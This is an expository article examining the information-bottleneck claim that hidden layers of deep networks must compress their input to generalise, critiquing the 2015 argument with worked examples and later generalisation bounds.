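# Input compression and generalisation in deep networks, and the worst-case error argument

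## Layers, mutual information and the generalisation gap

A deep neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of intermediate, or hidden, layers to produce a prediction. Such networks often do well on data outside their training set, and one explanation is that the layers help by discarding information. For example, a network can recognise a cat without keeping the exact colour of the sofa behind it. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, make the stronger claim that the hidden layers must compress the input for the network to generalise. Their claim combines information theory, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, with statistical learning theory, which studies how far success on a sample carries over to new cases.

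### A network as a chain of layers

In a feedforward network, each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. The layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first layer works on the input X, the last produces a predicted label, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Theorists treat X and its correct label Y as random variables with an unknown joint distribution.

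Training adjusts the weights using a training set S of n labelled examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights. At each step, it picks a small random batch of examples, computes how the error on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Training usually takes many passes (epochs) through S. SGD has no explicit term for information or for data outside S.

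Any hidden layer divides the network into an encoder, φ, which maps the input X to the layer's activity, and a decoder, which maps that activity to the output. This activity is the representation, T = φ(X). *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) treats the whole layer as a single random variable instead of studying its neurons one by one, and the rest of the analysis depends on that choice.

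The quantity of practical interest is the expected error on new data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, split it into irreducible error, which no predictor could avoid, an approximation gap, which reflects how badly the network fits even its training data, and the generalisation gap. The generalisation gap is the expected error on new data minus the error on the training set. A network that mislabels 1% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. A network that guesses at random has almost no gap and is useless, so a small gap is only part of good performance. (Tishby and Zaslavsky attach the phrase "generalization gap" to something else, a shortfall in bits of information about Y.)

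### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. Suppose X takes the values 1 to 8 with equal probability. Three yes-or-no questions pick out the value, so H(X) = 3 bits. Now let a layer sort the inputs into two groups, 1–4 and 5–8, and let T be the group. Someone who knows T still faces four equally likely inputs, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is the reduction:

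I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) pointed out in *The information bottleneck method* that raising 2 to this power gives the average number of groups into which T divides the inputs, which here is 2¹ = 2.

Suppose also that the label Y is "low" for inputs 1–4 and "high" for inputs 5–8. Different ways of grouping the inputs compare as follows, in bits.

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Superfluous information |
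|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs kept apart | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Low and high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd and even | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything in one group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is I(X;T|Y), the information the representation retains about the input beyond what is relevant to the label. Because T depends on Y only through X, I(X;T) = I(X;T|Y) + I(T;Y). Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, call the first term superfluous information and the second predictive information. The low/high and odd/even groupings compress the input equally, but only one of them helps predict the label.

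Mutual information also does not depend on the form of a rule. There are 35 ways to split eight inputs into two groups of four, and every one of them gives I(X;T) = 1 bit, whether the rule behind it is simple or arbitrary. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that, for deterministic functions, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple class of rules from an essentially random one. They address this by making the labels slightly random, with probabilities that depend on how close an input lies to the decision boundary.

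Activations in real networks are continuous, and *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that I(X;T) can be infinite for such activations. In the small discrete example, I(X;T) is finite.

### The data processing inequality

If one variable depends on X only through T, it can carry no more information about X than T does. This is the data processing inequality. A feedforward network meets the condition at every step, since each layer computes its activity from the previous layer alone. Writing T₁, T₂ and so on for successive layers gives two chains:

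H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Later layers hold no more information than earlier ones about either the input or the label. If the first layer sorts the eight inputs into four pairs, with 1 and 2 in the same pair, the second can merge pairs, but no later layer can separate 1 from 2.

Depth helps even though the hidden layers add no information about Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky's explanation is that a single neuron can usually separate two classes only when a flat boundary runs between them. The classes in the raw input rarely have such a boundary, so the hidden layers rearrange the input until one exists. This makes the information about Y easier to use, a change that mutual information does not measure.

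The inequality allows I(X;T) to stay the same from layer to layer. A network whose layers are all invertible, for example, keeps all 3 bits to the end. The inequality also compares different layers at a single point in training. It doesn't imply that I(X;T) for a given layer falls as training goes on, which is a separate, empirical claim.

### The information bottleneck

The minimal sufficient statistic, an old idea from statistics, is a candidate for the ideal representation. T is a *sufficient statistic* of X for Y if it contains all the information X has about the label Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). A copy of the input is trivially sufficient. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, which means that it groups the inputs as coarsely as possible without losing label information. In the table, the first three representations are sufficient,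 but only the low/high grouping is minimal.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a larger example in their experiments, with twelve binary inputs representing twelve points on a sphere. The inputs have 4,096 possible patterns, which fall into 64 classes of rotated copies. Rotating the sphere doesn't change the labelling rule, so predicting the label requires only the class, and the 12-bit input can be compressed to at most 6 bits without losing information about the label. The classes can't be merged into just two because the labels are slightly random and their probabilities can differ between classes.

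Exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special distributions. Tishby and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement, letting T depend on X partly by chance and letting it lose some label information. Their information bottleneck objective is to choose the encoder that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. At β = 0, putting everything in one group is best, and as β grows the objective favours finer detail. In the eight-input example, the single group scores 0, the low/high grouping scores 1 − β, and keeping all eight apart scores 3 − β. Lower scores are better, so the low/high grouping wins whenever β exceeds 1, and keeping all eight apart never wins.

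The 1999 paper used speech as its motivating example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so anyone interested only in the words can discard nearly all of the signal. However, the paper assumed that the joint distribution of X and Y was known, so there was no gap between the sample and the true distribution, and compression was a goal in its own right. Any link between compression and generalisation needs a further argument.

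The *information plane* is a plot of the same trade-off, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. Each layer is a point. The optimal representations for all values of β trace a curve, and no layer can lie above it. In the example, the curve climbs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then runs flat, because extra bits about the input add no information about the label. Plotting one layer repeatedly during training gives a path, and leftward movement along it is input compression.

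### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound, in the definition of Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, is an upper bound on the gap between the error on the training data and the error over the whole data distribution. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the simplest kind. Take one network, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its error rate on n independent examples is an average of n independent trials, and such averages rarely stray far from the true rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

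error on new data ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the added allowance is about 1.5 percentage points. The chance of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the inequality fails is at most 1 in 100, and this probability does not apply to the next image.

A trained network breaks the assumption, because SGD selected it for its low error on those same examples. The standard remedy is to require the inequality to hold for all M candidate networks at once. Each candidate has its own small chance of failure, and these chances add up, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). The bound is "worst case" because the allowance has to cover the candidate whose training error is most misleading, even if training would never produce that candidate. With the same n and δ, a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates needs an allowance of about 19 points. A list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ needs 186 points, which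 makes the bound vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 100%.

A vacuous or loose bound is not evidence that a network is bad. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) gave upper bounds on error of 58.2% for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 93.5% for the larger ImageNet. These were the best results of their type at the time. An earlier method had given a bound of 100% on CIFAR-10, which is vacuous because it holds for every classifier.

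A change in the quantity behind a bound does not imply a change in error either. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained one image network under three settings of optimiser and learning rate. The path norm, a measure of weight size used in some bounds, moved from around 10⁵ to around 10⁻¹ and back up again, while the test error barely changed. Showing that a quantity makes the bound large is therefore not enough to show that it makes the error large.

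Holding back some labelled data and testing on it is enough to certify a network's error. The share held back is usually 10 to 35 percent, according to Picard-Weibel and colleagues. Bounds computed from the training data remove the need to hold data back, but much of their appeal to theorists is the hope that they will explain *why* networks generalise. Looseness is a bigger problem for that purpose than for certification.

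### Compressing the input and compressing the weights

In this literature, "compression" has two meanings. Input compression means a low or falling I(X;T), so the layer keeps few bits about each input when the weights are held fixed. Weight compression refers to how many bits it takes to write down the trained weights.

Weight compression gives bounds of the kind above without using I(X;T). A network that L bits can describe is one of at most 2ᴸ candidates, so L ln 2 replaces ln M. Lotfi and colleagues got their figures with a refined version of this idea, and Finzi and colleagues extended it to language models by storing each weight in only a few bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) achieves much shorter descriptions by training a "student" model on samples that the student generates itself. A stronger "teacher" model chooses among the samples, and the code records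 only the choices. For language models trained with the best balance of size and data, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and it gives the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters.

Neither a short description of the network nor compression of its input implies the other. A network that copies its input has a very short description but does not compress the input. A network that stores an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n training images, and outputs only that label, has I(X;T) of at most 1 bit but a description that grows with n. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, remark that the two notions developed separately, which leaves it unclear whether they are aspects of one property or different phenomena with the same name. They prove an inequality that connects the two notions when the network learns its encoder from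 the data.

### Four questions about input compression

Much of the dispute over input compression comes from confusing four questions that need different evidence. The first is whether compression is necessary, meaning that every network that generalises well has a low I(X;T). A single network that generalises well while retaining its input would refute this. The second is whether compression is sufficient, meaning that a low I(X;T) guarantees a small generalisation gap. Settling this requires a theorem or a counterexample. The third is whether compression occurs in ordinary training, which has to be measured. The fourth is whether compression has a causal effect, meaning that changing I(X;T) while holding everything else fixed would change the gap.

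Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but "not the only or necessary way". It is harder to establish whether compression causes better generalisation, because whatever changes I(X;T) usually changes other things too. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) reports on a small image network trained with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, I(X;T) fell, while accuracy first rose and then dropped. Compression will therefore appear to help or harm the network depending on which penalties an experimenter tries.

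## The 2015 argument that hidden layers must compress

Tishby and Zaslavsky argue in a few paragraphs of a five-page paper that compression is necessary for generalisation. The paper reports no experiments, and its only picture of a network on the information plane is a sketch showing a hypothesised path for the layers. The claim therefore rests on theory, mostly on one earlier set of theorems.

### The argument in four steps

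A learner does not know the true joint distribution of X and Y, so it must estimate I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from n examples, treating the sample frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Î denotes such an estimate.

1. The estimates have limited error. Tishby and Zaslavsky take this from Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*. They give the error as of order K|Y|/√n for I(T;Y) and K/√n for I(X;T), where K is the number of distinct values T can take and |Y| is the number of labels.
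2. The complexity of a representation is "not precisely" K but its effective description length, so 2^I(X;T) can stand in for K.
3. Allowing for the largest possible error at each level of I(X;T) turns the estimated trade-off into a worst-case curve. This curve has a best point, at R*(n) bits.
4. The raw input is far more complex than R*(n), so it cannot guarantee good generalisation. "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", and the hidden layers have to supply it.

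Tishby and Zaslavsky give no numbers, so the figures below are illustrative. They assume two labels, set the unknown constant in the error term to 1, and use made-up values for the estimated label information. The guarantee is that estimate minus 2 × 2^I(X;T)/√n. All values are in bits.

| I(X;T) | Estimated I(T;Y) | Guarantee, n = 10,000 | Guarantee, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
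| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.90 | **0.74** | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.63 | **0.92** |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.98 | −0.30 | 0.85 |

Each extra bit retained about the input doubles the penalty, while the gain in label information shrinks. With 10,000 examples, the guarantee is best at 3 bits. At 6 bits, the penalty is 1.28 bits, more than the label contains, so the guarantee is vacuous. With a million examples, the guarantee is best at 4 bits. Quadrupling the data allows one more bit at the same penalty, so the argument implies less compression as the training set grows.

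### Their generalisation gap and complexity gap

Tishby and Zaslavsky also compare a trained network with the best point on the worst-case curve. Their generalisation gap is the label information that the network's prediction Ŷ fails to capture, I(X;Y|Ŷ), minus the loss at that point. Their complexity gap is I(X;Ŷ) − R*(n), which they describe as a bound on the network's unnecessary complexity.

The first of these is the information a network loses about the label minus the loss under the best guarantee, so it differs from the usual generalisation gap. Suppose the input determines the label, so that there is 1 bit to capture. With 10,000 examples, the best guarantee in the table is 0.74 bits, a loss of 0.26. A network that guesses at random loses the whole bit, so its gap is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 bits, although its usual generalisation gap is close to zero. A network whose predictions carry 0.90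 bits about the label loses 0.10, so its gap is 0.10 − 0.26 = −0.16 bits. The gap can be negative because a network can do better than the guarantee.

If a classifier outputs only a yes-or-no prediction, that output carries at most 1 bit about the input. Since R*(n) is 3 bits here, the classifier's complexity gap is at most −2, regardless of its hidden layers.

### What the 2010 theorems prove

The 2015 paper prints the first inequality as

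I(T;Y) ≤ Î(T;Y) + O(K|Y|/√n).

This limits the true label information from above, so it rules out a representation that is much better than it looks. The argument needs the opposite assurance, that the representation is not much worse than it looks. Here the slip is harmless, because Shamir and colleagues proved a two-sided result. For an encoder fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

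|I(T;Y) − Î(T;Y)| ≤ (3K + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n) + ((|Y| + 1)(K + 1) − 4)/n.

The proof shows that replacing one example changes the estimate by at most (3K + 2) ln n/n, and a standard inequality converts this into a limit on the estimate's total deviation from its average. The resulting bound does not depend on |X|, the number of possible inputs. Its last term covers the estimate's systematic bias and is the only one that depends on the number of labels. That term shrinks quickly as n grows, so the published theorem is better in that respect than the 2015 summary of it. The theorem also has a factor of ln n that the summary leaves out.

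With δ = 0.01 and a million examples, the constants are large enough to move the best point from 4 bits to 1. The allowance is 0.28 bits for two equal groups, 0.48 for four and 0.90 for eight. Subtracting these from the earlier estimates leaves guarantees of 0.324, 0.317 and 0.003 bits. With 10,000 examples, even two groups need an allowance of 1.84 bits, and there is no useful guarantee at any level of compression. R*(n) therefore depends heavily on how tight a theorem has been proved, as well as on the data.

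A more serious mismatch concerns Tishby and Zaslavsky's statement that the bounds "do not depend on the cardinality of X". This is true only for an encoder chosen without looking at the sample, but training fits the encoder to the sample. For that case Shamir and colleagues proved a second theorem, whose leading term grows with √(K|X|) ln n/√n, so the sample has to be large compared with K times the number of possible inputs. In their 2023 review of the field, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun also include |X| when they restate the 2010 result. The worst-case curve has the same problem, because every point on the estimated trade-off is an encoder optimised on the sample.

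Shamir and colleagues note that their second theorem can still be useful when Y has many possible values and K is much smaller. That describes some clustering problems, where Y stands for a large set of features, but not sorting photographs into ten classes, where |Y| is tiny and |X| is enormous.

### Information about the label and classification error

These theorems all limit the error in an estimate of mutual information, not the error rate of a classifier. Tishby and Zaslavsky cite the 2010 paper for a link between the two, but the link in that paper is narrower than they suggest. Shamir and colleagues treat each document as a large sample of words drawn from a single class. The chance of mistaking one class for another then falls exponentially with the length of the document, and it falls faster when the classes differ more in their distributions over T. These differences are larger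 on average when I(T;Y) is higher. Shamir and colleagues describe the relationship as "not direct", and get a simple formula only when the classes are evenly spread. An image classifier has to label a single image, without many independent draws from the same class.

Another difficulty is that, by the data processing inequality, earlier layers carry at least as much label information as later ones. If a three-bit layer is guaranteed 0.74 bits of label information, so are every earlier layer and the raw input. The worst-case curve is about true label information, and keeping more of the input never reduces it. Tishby and Zaslavsky themselves say that the input layer contains more information about Y than the hidden layers.

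Extra detail in T makes the decoder harder to learn. A lookup-table decoder learns the most common label separately for each value of T. With 10,000 examples and 8 values, it has an average of 1,250 examples per value. With 5,000 values it has only two, and it will often be wrong. This intuition behind the 2015 argument is sound, and rigorous sample-complexity results for fixed encoders make it precise. However, it treats the values of T as unrelated. The decoder in a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar activations, so it can learn about many values of T from one example. Neither K nor I(X;T) measures that similarity.

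### Replacing the number of values with the number of bits

Tishby and Zaslavsky replace K with 2^I(X;T) without deriving the step. The two quantities are equal only in special cases, such as when a fixed rule sorts the inputs into equally likely groups. In general, I(X;T) is at most log₂ K, so 2^I(X;T) is at most K. The substitution can make the penalty smaller than the theorem allows, but never larger.

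2^I(X;T) can be much smaller than K. Suppose a layer puts half of all inputs into one group and spreads the rest evenly over 1,024 small groups. Then I(X;T) is 6 bits and 2^I(X;T) is 64, but K is 1,025. Substituting 2^I(X;T) for K therefore makes the theorem's allowance about sixteen times too small.

Shamir and colleagues did prove a version that contains I(X;T). In simplified form,

|I(T;Y) − Î(T;Y)| ≤ √(C ln(|Y|/δ)/n) × [C₁ ln n √(K·I(X;T)) + C₂ K^(3/4) I(X;T)^(1/4) + C₃ Î(X;T)].

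The formula still contains K. For a fixed K, no term grows faster than linearly in I(X;T), so the theorem has no counterpart to the doubling penalty that bends the worst-case curve so sharply. The theorem also holds for encoders fitted to the sample, which seems to be what a trained network needs. The drawback is in the constants, which depend only on the distributions of X and Y, according to the theorem's statement. In the proof, C₁ and C₂ are multiples of 1/p_min, where p_min is the probability of the rarest input.

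Probabilities add up to 1, so the rarest of |X| inputs has a probability of at most 1/|X|. The constants are therefore at least as large as the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10²³⁶. If we count only the images in the training set, and all n are different, the rarest has a probability of at most 1/n, so the constant is at least n. Dividing it by √n still leaves a bound that grows with more data.

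Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning*, came closer to what the 2015 argument needs. Their bound is on the generalisation gap in the usual sense, measured with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. It uses the estimated Î(X;T), which a learner can compute, where the earlier theorem needed the unknown true value. The leading term is

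A √Î(X;T) × ln n/√n, with A = (√2 B/p_min)(1 + 1/√|X|) and B = 1 + √ln((|Y| + 4)/δ).

The bound contains the same 1/p_min, and another of its terms still grows with K. The theorem also requires a finite set of inputs, each with a probability of at least some fixed minimum.

The twelve-input experiment described earlier, which has 4,096 possible patterns, shows how large the problem is. If all the patterns are equally likely, the constant is as small as possible. Even then, with two labels, δ = 0.01 and I(X;T) = 6 bits, the leading term falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) only when n exceeds roughly 1.4 trillion, by which point the learner would have seen each pattern hundreds of millions of times.

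In *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) explain why the constant has this form. An input with probability p turns up on average once in every 1/p draws. A sample large enough to make either bound small is also large enough to contain almost every possible input, most of them many times over, and the bounds' guarantee of good performance depends on this coverage. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues argue that better mathematics could not remove this requirement entirely, because the theorems place no restriction on the encoder or on the rule that links inputs to labels, and without one a sample gives no information about inputs outside it.

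As late as 2023, Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet given a rigorous and valid sample-complexity bound to justify controlling the information bottleneck. They offered a theorem to provide one.

### How few values a good representation needs

All of these bounds depend on K, so it helps to know how small K can be without losing much label information. An optimal representation is known to need at most |X| + 1 values, but for images this limit is too large to be useful. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (Hirche and Winter, 2020) showed that, regardless of the number of possible inputs, a nearly optimal representation needs at most (2/ε)^|Y| values, where ε sets the accuracy.

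An input matters to the task only through the probabilities it gives to the labels. *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (2018) describes these probabilities as a point in a space with |Y| − 1 dimensions. With two labels, that space is the interval from 0 to 1. However many inputs there are, one can cover the space with a limited number of small regions and merge all the inputs that fall into the same region. Each input's label probabilities then differ from those of its group by at most ε.

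For two labels and ε = 0.01, the formula allows up to 40,000 values, and the loss is at most 0.16 bits of label information. For ten labels the limit is about 10²³, which is too large to be useful in practice. The result is much stronger when each input has exactly one correct label, because K = |Y| is then enough and no label information is lost. Hirche and Winter count MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR among such datasets. The low/high grouping of the eight inputs is a small example.

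The argument depends on allowing representations that are only near-optimal. *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (2023) proves that, for a wide family of distributions, an exactly optimal representation needs more values than the input has.

The result supplies a reason, missing from the 2015 argument, to think that a representation with small K can also be a good one. For ten classes with unambiguous labels, K = 10 and 60,000 examples, the error term K|Y|/√n is about 0.41 bits, against up to 3.3 bits of label information. (With the constants from the fixed-encoder theorem at δ = 0.01, it is 3.6 bits, which is vacuous again.) But the existence of a ten-valued representation doesn't show that a trained network has found one. To build it, the learner would have to know the correct label of every input, which is the problem it was trying to solve. The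 result also doesn't imply that a network with a larger K will do badly.

### From a missing guarantee to a necessary condition

Even if all the premises held, with good constants, the conclusion would not follow. The bounds imply that if the representation is simple, the estimate is reliable. The claim that compression is necessary is the inverse, that if the representation is not simple, the error is large. To support it, Tishby and Zaslavsky would need a lower bound on error, a theorem that every network with a high I(X;T) must generalise badly.

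The eight-input example shows that a network can generalise without compressing its input, so no theorem can prove that compression is always necessary. In this network, the first layer copies the input, so I(X;T) is 3 bits, the maximum. The decoder outputs "low" for 1–4 and "high" for 5–8, which is correct for every input, seen or unseen. Some trained networks also generalise without compressing.

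Compression isn't needed even to guarantee that a network will generalise, because other guarantees don't depend on I(X;T). Testing on held-back examples certifies the error rate however much information about the input the hidden layers retain, and some bounds rely instead on short descriptions of the weights.

The bound in the 2015 paper applies to the final prediction as well as to the hidden layers, if the prediction is treated as a representation with K = |Y| values. For a fixed network with two possible outputs, K = 2, so the bound on the prediction is as tight as it can be for any representation that distinguishes the two classes, even if the hidden layers keep the whole input until the last step.

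The argument shows only that a hidden layer must compress for this bound, applied to that layer, to be small. The 2015 paper comes close to stating this condition when it describes reaching a point where "the worst case generalization error is tolerable". The preceding sentence omits the condition, and this stronger version made the argument famous.

### The case for using the bound anyway

A learner never sees the true distribution, so it must choose between representations using only a sample. It is reasonable to prefer the one with the best guarantee, even if others might turn out better. On this reading, R*(n) is a criterion for choosing a representation, and the argument does not need to show that complex representations fail. Shamir and colleagues likewise treat I(X;T) as a regularisation term, a penalty added during training to discourage overfitting, and say that their theorem "provides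 motivation" for it.

A loose bound can still rank options correctly, for example if it overstates every error by the same amount. Vera and colleagues concede that their bound may not be the tightest, and they test whether its information term moves with the real generalisation gap. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did so as they varied the noise in the representation, and it also changed when they replaced the true labels with random ones. This is evidence that I(X;T) can be a useful signal in such settings, but it is only a correlation, and the experiments gave no usable value for the bound itself.

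The problem with this defence is that the looseness multiplies the penalty rather than adding a fixed amount, so it changes the ranking. In the worked example, replacing a constant of 1 with the proven constants moved the best point from 4 bits to 1 bit, with the same data and estimates. A learner who followed the proven bound would discard label information that a million examples could easily support. The bound can justify a general preference for simpler representations, but it can't determine how much compression is enough, which is what R*(n) was supposed to provide.

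### Averages instead of worst cases

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning* (2022), Jeon and Van Roy suggested that existing bounds for deep networks are loose because they are worst-case bounds. Some of these bounds grow exponentially with depth, since in the worst case each layer multiplies the error from the layer before. Jeon and Van Roy instead ask how well a learner does on average.

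Jeon and Van Roy assume that the rule linking inputs to outputs is drawn at random from a known range of possibilities. An ideal learner predicts each output in turn, using all the examples so far. Its error on a prediction is the mismatch between the probabilities it gives and the true ones. They prove that the expected error at each step equals the information the learner gains about the rule at that step. A high expected error therefore means that the learner is learning quickly, and the error can't stay high indefinitely if the rule contains a limited amount of information.

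The learner does not need to know the rule exactly. Let H_ε be the smallest amount of information about the rule that allows predictions with an average error of at most ε. The number of examples needed to bring the average error down to ε, written n_ε, then satisfies

H_ε/ε ≤ n_ε ≤ ⌈2H_(ε/2)/ε⌉.

For instance, if an error of 0.1 nats requires 50 nats of information about the rule, the learner needs at least 500 examples. This framework gives a lower limit as well as an upper one, so it can support claims of necessity, which the 2015 argument could not.

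The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters when the data are generated by deep networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero. It grows at most with the square of the depth when the networks generating the data have unlimited width but a limited total weight in each layer. In *Sample Complexity versus Depth* (2022), Jeon and Van Roy obtained roughly linear growth with depth for a related family of layered rules.

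These results are averages over a range of rules, so they give no guarantee for any particular rule. They also describe an ideal learner that knows this range in advance and uses every example perfectly, which SGD does not do.

Jeon and Van Roy say that their measure, H_ε, is equivalent to one in the original information bottleneck work, but they apply it to information about the *rule*, whereas Tishby and Zaslavsky limit the information a layer keeps about each *input*. A learner can acquire the few nats measured by H_ε while its hidden layers keep all the information about the input.

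## How many examples a compressed input needs

Tishby later recast the 2015 argument as a bound on the usual generalisation gap, based on counting the ways of labelling a compressed input. The bound requires a fixed encoder, chosen without using the training set, so that the learner fits only a decoder. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that this condition is met in practice when a developer trains the early layers on a large public dataset, freezes them, and trains only the last layers on a separate, smaller dataset.

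### Counting the labellings

Suppose that T takes K values and there are two labels. A decoder gives each value a label, so there are 2ᴷ possible decoders. The bound for a finite list of candidates then applies with M = 2ᴷ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every decoder on the list satisfies

gap ≤ √( (K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

This much is rigorous. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, goes a step further in a chapter written with Amichai Painsky and Tishby. The chapter replaces K with 2^I(X;T), as the 2015 paper did, but this time it gives a reason. A large input, such as an image, has about 2^H(X) values that are at all likely to occur, and these are about equally likely. Each value of T collects about 2^H(X|T) of them. Dividing one number by the other leaves 2^I(X;T) groups, which a decoder can label in 2^(2^I(X;T)) ways. The result is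 the *input compression bound*:

gap ≤ √( (2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The published formula drops the factor ln 2, which makes it slightly looser than necessary. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following limits on the gap, in percentage points.

| I(X;T) in bits | n = 50,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 13 | 29 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 81 | 18 |
| 17 | 114 (vacuous) | 26 |

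Removing one bit from the representation halves 2^I(X;T), which has nearly the same effect on the bound as doubling the training set. Shwartz-Ziv therefore treats M bits of compression as equivalent to multiplying the number of training examples by 2ᴹ. In the 2015 version, each extra bit quadrupled the data required.

### Why typical inputs do not give the count

The step from K to 2^I(X;T) relies on the asymptotic equipartition property, a theorem about long random sequences. If a sequence has L independent parts, then as L grows, nearly all the probability falls on a *typical set* of about 2^H sequences, each with a probability of about 2^(−H).

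A learning problem has inputs of a fixed size, but Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that the theorem holds only in the limit of large L, and that H(X) grows with L. A bound containing 2^H(X) is useful only if H(X) is at most about log₂ n, and they put log₂ n at 30 bits or less for almost all datasets in use. The typical set therefore becomes reliable only when the entropy is far too large for the bound to be useful.

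The paper's example is an input with 2³⁰ binary parts (about a billion), each of which equals 1 with probability 2⁻³⁰. Its entropy is about 31.4 bits (the paper gives 22, the same quantity in nats). The typical-set reasoning doesn't hold here, because it would require about 2³¹ likely inputs, all with similar probabilities. The input with no 1s has a probability of 37%, and the 2³⁰ inputs with a single 1 share another 37%. The remaining 26% is spread over inputs with two or more 1s, of which about 2⁵⁹ have exactly two. A list of inputs that covers 99% of the probability needs about 2¹¹⁵ entries.

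Even a billion independent parts were not enough here, because almost all of them carry almost no information. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also worked out how much independence can help in general. Without it, the probability that an input is more than 1/ε times as surprising as average is at most ε. With infinitely many independent parts, this bound becomes 1 − e^(−ε). For ε = 0.01, the bound falls from 0.01 to 0.00995.

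Compression creates another difficulty. The argument needs the number of values T can take, but T can be unevenly distributed even when all inputs are equally likely. In the earlier example of one large group and 1,024 small ones, 2^I(X;T) was far smaller than the number of groups, and a decoder has to label every group.

### A bound that allows for rare inputs

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a theorem that uses entropy without assuming a typical set. It covers binary labels and any discrete input with finite entropy. The main idea is to ignore rare inputs and count the labellings of the rest.

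An input is rare if its probability is below a chosen threshold α, and common otherwise. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/α inputs are common. Each classifier has a simplified version that gives the same labels to common inputs and labels every rare input 0. There are at most 2^(1/α) simplified classifiers, so the finite-list bound applies to them. A classifier and its simplified version can disagree only on rare inputs, so their errors differ by at most the total probability of those inputs.

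The surprise of an input, log₂(1/p(x)), has an average equal to the entropy H(X) by definition. Surprise is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds H(X)/ε with probability at most ε. Setting α = 2^(−H(X)/ε) therefore keeps the total probability of the rare inputs at or below ε and leaves at most 2^(H(X)/ε) common ones.

The full proof must also limit how often rare inputs appear in the training set. It divides the permitted error into three parts and leaves some slack, which turns H(X)/ε into 6H(X)/ε. Up to modest constant factors, the gap is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ for any learning algorithm, provided that

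n ≥ ( 2^(6H(X)/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε².

For a compressed input, T replaces X. If the fixed encoder is deterministic, H(T) = I(X;T), so the formula applies directly to the number of bits the layer retains. If the encoder adds noise, H(T) is larger than I(X;T), and the guarantee is weaker.

The theorem confirms part of Tishby's idea, since for a given ε the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. But it also grows exponentially with 1/ε, which is not part of the heuristic. For a gap of at most 10 points with 1 bit of entropy, the heuristic gives about 280 examples and the theorem about 10²⁰. With 10 bits, the figures are about 51,000 and 10¹⁸².

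### An input with one bit of entropy that is hard to learn

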